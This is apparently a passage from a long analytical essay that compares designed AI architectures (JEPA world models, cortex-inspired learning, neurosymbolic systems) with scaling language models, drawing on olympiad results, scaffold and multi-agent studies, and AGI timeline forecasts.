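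Scale also helped V-JEPA 2. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. A larger encoder added 1.5 points and longer training 0.8. Using sharper and longer clips as well brought accuracy to 88.2%, a total gain of 4.0 points. If a JEPA led to general AI, advocates of scaling could fairly claim part of the credit. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and got leading results for models of that size on questions about videos.

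### Smaller and faster world models

LeWorldModel, the system with the two-term objective, has about 15 million parameters and can be trained on one graphics card in a few hours. It represents each frame as 192 numbers and makes a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing system that uses a large pretrained encoder.

Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat two earlier JEPA methods at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse than the one with the pretrained encoder at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse than both at the easiest task, finding a way between two rooms. The researchers suspect the two-room world is too simple to fill a bell-shaped distribution in 192 dimensions.

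To check whether the model had learned any physics, they also measured its prediction error when something odd happened. The error jumped when an object moved to a random place, but rose much less when an object changed colour. That is roughly what one would want from a model that keeps physically important information and ignores the rest. The model can still plan only over short periods, because its prediction errors build up with each step.

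Other researchers have extended the approach. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to act immediately and to plan, much like the fast and slow modes in LeCun's paper. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies a JEPA to self-driving cars and cites recent work on planning at several levels and on updating the world model during planning. *GURU* (2026) describes proofs that a world model trained with the bell-curve term will recover the hidden variables behind its observations, as long as the rules of its surroundings stay the same and the noise takes a simple form. Real surroundings often break both conditions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) summed up a group of papers from LeCun's circle in May as proof that the JEPA target is sound and evidence that current models are still brittle.

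### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts AMI's first funding round at about $1 billion. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. AMI had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

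A billion dollars is a lot for a new company, but only about a fiftieth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. AMI's lack of a product after less than a year is therefore weak evidence against LeCun's approach, though it also means outsiders don't yet have much reason to believe in that approach.

### How much of LeCun's design exists

Researchers have built versions of the perception module, the world model and the actor, and shown that they work together on short physical tasks. The cost module in these experiments is much simpler than the one LeCun described. It usually measures the distance to a goal image, with no intrinsic drives or critic.

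The configurator is still a proposal. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of the design and did not say how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. He was also unsure about the short-term memory and whether a stack of JEPAs could learn the right levels of abstraction from video. These gaps matter because a month-long project depends on choosing good subgoals and remembering what happened.

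A larger gap separates the experiments from general AI. None of these world models has written a legal argument, proved a theorem or repaired a large program. LeCun expects abstract knowledge to grow out of physical knowledge, as it seems to in children, but nobody has shown this in a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in 蒋's article that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether representing physical reality would produce intelligence that generalizes.

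### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong kind of system, but he thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm that the human brain uses. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes believes nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language or mathematics depending on the signals it receives.

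The size of the genome supports part of this theory. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify what an adult knows, and most of it has to come from learning. Byrnes adds that evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

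The genome argument is good evidence that a compact learning system can produce general intelligence, but weaker evidence that the system is simple. A basic transformer takes a few hundred lines of code, and the genome's 750 megabytes could hold something thousands of times more complicated.

In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns a model of the world and uses it to come up with thoughts and plans. Older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, supply rewards for things like food, warmth and company. Other circuits learn to predict those rewards, so a person drops an unpromising plan before acting on it and develops a promising one further. This combines reinforcement learning with planning and has much in common with LeCun's actor, world model, intrinsic cost and critic. LeCun specifies a way to train his world model, whereas Byrnes says nobody knows how the cortex learns.

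An AI of this kind would learn from people without copying them. A person who hears something confusing, for example, notices the confusion and asks about it instead of repeating the words. Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language and developed a new sign language with its own grammar. He would expect a brain-like AGI running a restaurant to learn on the job, as a new owner does. Developers of language models would more likely collect records from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for training.

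### Could one graphics card be enough?

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. For Chinchilla, one of those models, a thousandth would be 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A good gaming card can perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that rate the training would take 68 days.

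The guess depends on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, which he did not defend in the essay. One reader estimated the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 500 times as much. The same graphics card would need 95 years to do that much computation, but renting enough chips in a data centre would cost only about $200,000. So even if Byrnes is badly wrong about the graphics card, a small company could perhaps afford the training.

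Memory might be a harder limit. Another reader suggested treating each of the brain's 100 trillion connections as one parameter. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, while a top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if most of those connections are redundant or hold far less information than a parameter does, and nobody knows enough about the cortex to say whether that is true.

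### Objections to Byrnes's theory

Some readers doubted that the cortex offers a better algorithm. Several newer kinds of network, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, process text quite differently from a transformer but perform roughly as well. One reader inferred that they all face the same bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. If a much better design existed, one might expect at least one of these networks to have clearly beaten the transformer.

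Another reader replied that the bottleneck could lie in what the networks have in common. They all learn by predicting text and adjust their parameters in the same basic way. Their similar results are a good reason not to expect much from rearranging a language model's internals. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's theory, which involves a different way of learning.

A related objection is that language models may already do what the cortex does. Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks AI researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. On this view, both systems build a large predictive model, and the main thing a language model lacks is an equivalent of the older brain regions that supply goals and rewards. General AI might then be a language model with some additions. This view is hard to rule out while neuroscientists disagree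 about what each layer of the cortex does. However, the cortex learns from far less data than a language model does.

Readers also questioned whether the brain is simple, since real neurons are messier than artificial ones. Byrnes calls it only "simple(ish)", and a messy organ can follow a simple principle. But he has no working model to show which details matter, and he describes existing simulations of the cortex as toys with no practical use.

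The most obvious objection is that if a far better method existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely arrive many years after they first become possible, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis as a long-unsolved problem, though it has since been proved with AI. He thinks the strongest argument is the cortex, which proves that at least one undiscovered learning algorithm exists.

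That answer defeats the claim that no such algorithm can exist, because the human brain shows that brain-like intelligence is possible. But it gives little reason to think that anyone is close to finding the algorithm, since researchers have always had the cortex to study. So far, no AI system has shown that engineers can reproduce brain-like intelligence.

### Joining neural networks to explicit rules

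Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at learning rules that apply to any input. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to output 1110, because nothing in its training had taught it to produce a 1 in the last position. A person who sees the same examples will usually guess the rule "output = input", which works for any number because it refers to a variable instead of particular digits.

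Modern language models copy odd numbers easily, but their training data contains many of them. Marcus thinks the underlying weakness remains and shows up as unreliable reasoning in unfamiliar cases. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a hybrid in which neural networks handle perception and learning, while symbols and rules handle explicit knowledge and reasoning. Researchers call such systems neurosymbolic.

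For example, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solves geometry problems by combining a program that applies written rules with a small language model trained only on geometry. Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The program first derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side. A line from that midpoint to the opposite corner divides the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match. The program can then conclude that the angles are equal.

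AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Its rule-based part could solve 14 alone, so the network's suggestions accounted for the other 11. DeepMind trained the network on 100 million software-generated examples, with no human proofs. A useless suggestion from the network doesn't invalidate the proof, because every step still has to follow from the rules.

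But people had to write those rules, which is much harder in law, management or cookery than in geometry. The older cognitive architectures had the same problem. Nobody has built the broader system Marcus proposed, which could acquire and use explicit knowledge in any field.

LeCun opposes building in special mechanisms for processing symbols. He treats reasoning as a search for actions or explanations that score low on a cost function, and he wants that search to be differentiable wherever possible so that the system can learn from it. He leaves open whether this covers every kind of human reasoning.

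It is also unclear what counts as neurosymbolic. A language model that writes a program and runs it is using symbols and exact rules, and Marcus has cited such models as support for his view. By that standard, Claude was part of a neurosymbolic system when it wrote the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also writes proofs in Lean. Marcus can reasonably say that exact rules made those results reliable. But the models learned to use the rules through ordinary training, and their networks contain no symbolic components, so the results support scaling a language model and giving it good tools at least as well.

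Some recent designs combine Marcus's approach with LeCun's. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a JEPA to predict the results of a robot's skills, and symbolic descriptions to plan longer tasks. *GURU*, a system for engineering work, divides the job among several agents and uses its JEPA as only "one carefully bounded component".

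## When designed structure has competed with scale, which has done better?

Researchers have rarely tested a heavily designed system and a general language model on the same problems under the same conditions. The closest thing to a recurring contest between them is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for people under 20. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42, and graders mark the whole argument rather than just the answer.

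### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search through possible proof steps in Lean. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the slowest solution took three days. AlphaProof also made up variations of each problem during the contest and trained on its own proofs of them, so its parameters kept changing as it worked.

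A year later, Google DeepMind switched to an advanced version of Gemini, its general language model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems within the students' time limit. SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the contest confirming that Gemini scored 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, but former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its answers.

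AI systems first got perfect scores at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, had solved all six problems. Huawei announced the same result for its Celia system. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and the organizers graded the answers. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

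| Year | System | Type | Points | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal proof with search | 28 | Up to three days | Translated the problems |
| 2025 | Gemini | General language model | 35 | 4.5 hours a day | No translation |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General language model | 35 | 4.5 hours a day | No translation |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 | Set limit | Banned |

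The change at Google DeepMind is the most informative part of this record. The company had the world's best specialized system and a strong commercial reason to keep using it, but within a year its general model did better in less time and with less help. So a gold medal did not require the elaborate structure of the 2024 system.

The record can't show that reasoning in ordinary language is a better method than formal proof, because the companies also had more compute, stronger base models and better reinforcement learning each year, and the problems changed. Formal systems improved as well. In 2025, the startup Harmonic solved five of the six problems with a system whose proofs Lean checked. A fair comparison would require rebuilding AlphaProof around a 2026 model and giving both approaches the same compute.

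The later systems also used designed structure. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model that officially scored 30 points in 2026, one above the gold cutoff. It generated a pool of candidate proofs, had other copies of the model score them, and sent the most promising to a final panel. This design is simple, but it involves more than having a language model answer a question once. Finding the six proofs it submitted took about 707 million tokens, roughly as much text as 5,000 novels.

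### Formal proof as a checking tool

Nemotron's result also shows why formal proof is still used. The model-based graders gave good marks to its proofs of problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave them one point each. Unlike Lean, a language model grading another language model's proof can accept a flawed argument because it reads well.

AlphaProof did all its work in formal language, whereas newer systems usually reason in ordinary words and use Lean to check the result. *Magenta* (2026) describes one that adds another check after Lean has accepted a proof. Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may leave out a case or change the question if the original problem was translated badly. A judge therefore compares the formal proof with the original problem and the informal solution, and rejects the result if anything important is missing. The judge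 relies on a language model, so translation errors can still get through even when Lean has verified the proof.

### How much a scaffold adds to one model

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, for improvements that don't require retraining. It is the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same rise in score without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50% alone and 60% with a scaffold. If a similar model would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60% alone, the scaffold has a gain of 5. They surveyed prompting methods, tools and scaffolds, among other techniques. Most had gains above 5 on some benchmark, and a few exceeded 20.

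Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from much weaker models. The gain also depends on the model and the task. For example, a scaffold can't improve a perfect score, though it might help on harder problems.

In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared their own scaffold, AutoFyn, with the model developers' own coding agents on the 2026 Olympiad. In each round of AutoFyn's work, a coordinating agent assigns tasks to other agents that explore, plan, build and review. The next round starts with an empty context window and only the notes saved from the previous round. AutoFyn also tries to refute each proof by searching small cases for counterexamples and using algebra software to look for mistakes.

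The AutoFyn scaffold raised the score of GLM 5.2, an open model, by 11.3 points out of 42 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.0. It added nothing for Claude Fable 5, which had no room to improve. The scaffolds differed in how long they ran and which tools they offered, so the extra points don't all come from AutoFyn's arrangement of parts.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a workflow in which a model solves a problem, reviews the solution, keeps shared notes and verifies the result. Open models trailed GPT-5.6 on most contests when every model used OpenAI's ordinary Codex agent. With the workflow, the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics, and nearly matched GPT-5.6 in chemistry.

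Strong models can still benefit from designed structure when the problems are hard enough. On Lean-Eval, a set of 304 formal proofs, the workflow solved 82.6%, compared with 36.8% in the official result for GPT-5.6. Lean checked every proof, so the solutions are almost certainly correct. But the workflow runs over many sessions, and some of the gain probably comes from the additional computation.

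On software tasks, elaborate scaffolds seem to add very little. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three coding scaffolds on seven models. Claude Code sends the most text to the model at each step, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal alternative, sends the least. On a set of hard tasks, Claude Code's average was 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. On a larger set, attempted by four of the models, the difference was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. None of the three scaffolds was best for every model. One repeated run would have looked like a real effect on its own, so small comparisons that find a winner deserve some suspicion.

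This agrees with Vats and Golev's comparison of general-purpose scaffolds. Companies keep building scaffolds anyway: *Harness Engineering* (2026) found more than two dozen actively maintained in July 2026, including one from every major vendor, though it also describes a countertrend towards minimal designs. A company might have other good reasons to build its own, such as convenience, lower cost or control over what the agent may do.

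Differences in what each scaffold supplies may explain why the results in mathematics and software seem to conflict. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both let a model run commands and see what happens, which is most of what it needs to repair a program. The olympiad workflows add repeated attempts and a separate check on each one, which a plain coding agent lacks. More instructions about how to work don't seem to help a capable model much.

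### When teams of agents help

Some designers go further and divide a job among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of whether this works. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also talk directly to one another.

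All the agents had the same tools and instructions, and each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent. The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
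| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% independent, −19% centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks, for understandable reasons. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news while a second reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. A single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the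 third agent did necessary work. Communication between the agents used up computation they needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict performance. A model's general ability had a clear positive effect, but the number of agents had no clear effect by itself. On results held back from the fitting, a simple version that used only ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation. The full version, which added many measures of how the agents coordinated, explained only 37.3%. However, the full version picked the best design in 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 54% for a rule based on ability alone.

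They also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. I wouldn't rely on that number, because it comes from dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first could easily be zero. It also doesn't fit the benchmark results neatly. A debating team helped slightly on Workbench, where the single agent scored 63%, and a coordinator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34%.

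The study's claim that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times rests on an estimate of wasted work, based on the tokens in agents' records. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The evidence on software is also thin, because each of the eight models attempted just 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the single agent and the best team amounts to about two solved tasks out of 160.

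Splitting information among agents can lead to worse decisions even when they have time to talk. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Teams from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Nobody knows why, but the result suggests that better models can overcome some problems of teamwork without a better team design.

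### Can enough agents solve harder problems?

In the October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam considers teams that get more compute with each new agent, rather than teams with a fixed budget. He argues that additional agents mostly add speed. They can solve many problems at once, but their ability to solve harder problems soon stops growing much, and in some experiments it may stop altogether. He says the data are limited and expects to revise his view as more arrive.

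Computer scientists have a long-established reason to expect limits on speed as well. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in order, Amdahl's law says that *n* workers finish it faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When 90% of a job can run in parallel, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and even a million can't finish it 10 times as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow classical laws of this kind, with the structure of the task limiting the speedup.

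Coordination adds further overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development projects, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This measures efficiency rather than software quality, so a company in a hurry might still want more than eight agents.

The best evidence against Naam's view appeared a month before his essay. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, a team of *k* agents succeeded about as often as 4*k* agents working alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could solve. A team of four also wrote a program of only 1,957 bytes for recognizing handwritten digits, compared with 3,160 for the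 best single agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents more likely to solve a problem, as well as faster. Suppose a problem needs two breakthroughs and an agent has a 1% chance of making each. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both, so among a hundred separate agents there is about a 1% chance that any will succeed. If they share the first breakthrough as soon as one of them makes it, the group has a 63% chance of making the first and then a 63% chance of making the second, or about 40% overall.

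This works only if the agents can recognize the first breakthrough. Park and colleagues found that communication helped when agents had plenty of compute and clear feedback, but that separate attempts could be better otherwise. Much research lacks clear feedback, so their result weakens Naam's argument less in open-ended science than in games and optimization problems.

The gains were also small in absolute terms. Teams of communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved at most 8.0% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks, compared with 4.6% for separate agents. A single copy of GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold. The two measures are not identical, but it seems much easier to get a large improvement on these games from a better model than from dozens of copies of a weaker one.

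Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished the essay on his blog, found the argument interesting but wasn't sure how much it mattered while the underlying models were improving so steadily. He added that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That would be a counterexample to Naam's argument if the same model had failed with only a few agents. Without such a comparison, the model itself may explain most of the success.

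Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to consider how quickly technology improves our ability to use many researchers at once, as well as how quickly it adds more of them. Naam's curves describe today's teams, and they could become steeper if models learn to share partial results and recognize when a teammate is right. Mythos 5's result is an early sign that this might happen.

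### How training absorbs a scaffold

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Other researchers wrote out worked examples for the model to imitate, or built software that explored several lines of reasoning and chose among them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason at length without being asked. Training built step-by-step reasoning into the network and also improved it, because the model could learn ways of reasoning that nobody had put in a prompt.

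Tool use followed a similar course. In 2022, researchers using a method called ReAct showed a model a few examples of reasoning mixed with commands such as web searches. A year later, Meta's Toolformer learned during training when to call a calculator or a search engine. Developers now let models practise with tools during reinforcement learning, so the models learn both to write commands and to recover when one fails.

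The same may be happening to teams of agents. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefits of multiple agents shrank as the base models improved, and strong single models often beat teams. They also expect some tasks that now need many steps of interaction to eventually need only one.

This history makes it hard to divide the credit between design and scale. Designers found the useful behaviour first, often cheaply and with a model already on sale. Training then made the behaviour more reliable and removed the need for the original design. Sutton's bitter lesson describes the training step well, but the design step supports Brooks's reply that people keep finding new places to apply their ingenuity. A scaffold that succeeds today is therefore a fair guide to what the next model will do without it.

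Some designed structure should remain useful even as models learn to do more themselves. A network can learn to plan, but training can't teach it what a program will print tomorrow or what a customer wrote this morning, so it needs tools and stored records to find out. A checker such as Lean is useful because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. Parts that bring in new information or test the model's work independently are therefore likely to last much longer than parts that only direct the model's reasoning.

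### Modules that nobody designed

Training can also produce structure inside a model. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined whether six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters separate different kinds of thinking as the human brain does. Brain scans suggest that people use largely distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about physical objects.

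The researchers prepared 46 tasks across those four areas. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each artificial neuron, they then calculated

(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and the sensitivity is 0.4, its score is 0.6. A neuron scores high when its activity differs between the two problems and the answer depends on that activity. The team selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%.

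The formula only approximates a neuron's effect, so the researchers also intervened directly. They replaced the activity of the neurons most important to one task with values from the alternative problem and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Area of the disrupted neurons | Drop in accuracy, other tasks in the same area | Drop in accuracy, tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
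| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

A model with disrupted language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly kept its ability to reason. With disrupted physical reasoning neurons, it wrote fluently but reached the wrong conclusions. The overall averages were 25.9 points within an area and 2.5 across areas, but formal reasoning dominates the first average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the pairs within an area. Giving the four areas equal weight lowers that average to about 19 points, which is still a large effect.

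The separation might reflect vocabulary, because social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. To test this, the researchers examined GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can represent such words but couldn't solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. That makes vocabulary an unlikely explanation, though GPT-2 is only one model and differs from the newer ones in many other ways.

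Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. If so, a large network apparently learns to avoid much of the compromise between tasks without a designer, which weakens the "Average Trap" argument of Liao and colleagues.

The similarity to the brain is less certain than the separation itself. The researchers assigned tasks to areas based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but many of these tasks haven't been tested on people in a scanner. The study also leaves open whether modularity improves a model's performance. The researchers cite a separate attempt to build brain-like specialists into a model, which made it easier to interpret and steer and preserved its reasoning performance, but this doesn't show that designed modules make a model more capable.

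These modules divide thinking by subject. LeCun and the designers of cognitive architectures instead divide it by function, into parts such as a planner, a lasting memory and a world model. A network could have separate circuits for arithmetic and social reasoning and still retain nothing from a session after it ends.

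## Which path is likely to get there sooner?

Among existing systems, general models have mostly outperformed those with designed structure. But critics of language models usually expect the winner to be a system that nobody has built yet. A forecast therefore has to weigh steady progress with a known method against the chance that someone finds a better method in time.

### What the 2025 survey asked

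The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Teun van der Weij, an AI safety researcher, notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were from universities and 19% were from companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that more than 60% expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic component, a view close to Gary Marcus's.

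The wording covers two different beliefs. One is that only adding compute and data to today's methods won't be enough, and the other is that those methods won't be enough even after years of improvement. An engineer who expects general AI to be a language model with better memory and a better training algorithm could answer "unlikely", and so could Yann LeCun, who wants to replace the language model.

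The first belief is easy to accept, because no leading company relies on scaling alone. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms supply about 45% of the growth in effective compute. The survey is therefore good evidence that most researchers expect new ideas to matter, but it provides little evidence about how big those ideas must be. It also doesn't show which path will get there sooner, since someone can think scaling is unlikely to work and still think every alternative is less likely to work soon. And the respondents answered before AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

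The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) sorts experts into camps and gives the dates each implies. Those who think scaling with incremental improvements is enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who want targeted innovations expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. The first two camps may disagree mainly about how large an improvement can be and still count as incremental.

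### Forecasts with dates

Most forecasts of general AI don't specify a path, and they use different milestones. In the table below, the figures for the researcher survey, the forecasting site Metaculus and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, come from Sarma and colleagues. The figures for Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its August update, and an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

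| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| 2025 | Steven Byrnes | The paradigm that replaces language models | "Probably 5 to 25 years" |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Nobel laureate level in several fields | One to two years |
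| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Median by the end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a much narrower achievement than general AI. The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

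The researchers' estimate of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey in 2022. But the same respondents gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Delays in adopting the technology might explain some of that 69-year gap, but Sarma and colleagues also warn that the wording of a question can change the answer substantially. They also mention a bias among forecasters, who have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked.

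Company leaders give the earliest dates, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun, but Claude Fable 5.2 still failed more than half of its freelance projects in November. This suggests that, to meet that forecast, AI would need another large improvement within months before it could do nearly all of a skilled person's work.

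The simplest method in the August update shows what the short forecasts depend on. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a factor of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

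Estimates of today's speed-up vary widely, but they change the date by only about two and a half years. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and autumn 2027 with a value of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The assumption of steady doubling matters more. If language models reach a barrier before they can automate coding, the method cannot show this in advance.

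Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, thinks that predictions of such barriers have a terrible record. He considers data inefficiency the strongest remaining candidate, though less of a problem for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. Even so, he told Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that there "might be multiple different paradigm shifts" on the way to superintelligence, so he is not relying on scaling alone.

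### How soon could another transformer arrive?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new paradigm wouldn't push general AI into the distant future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The transformer is nine years old, so his median estimate for the next advance of that size is nine years from now. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

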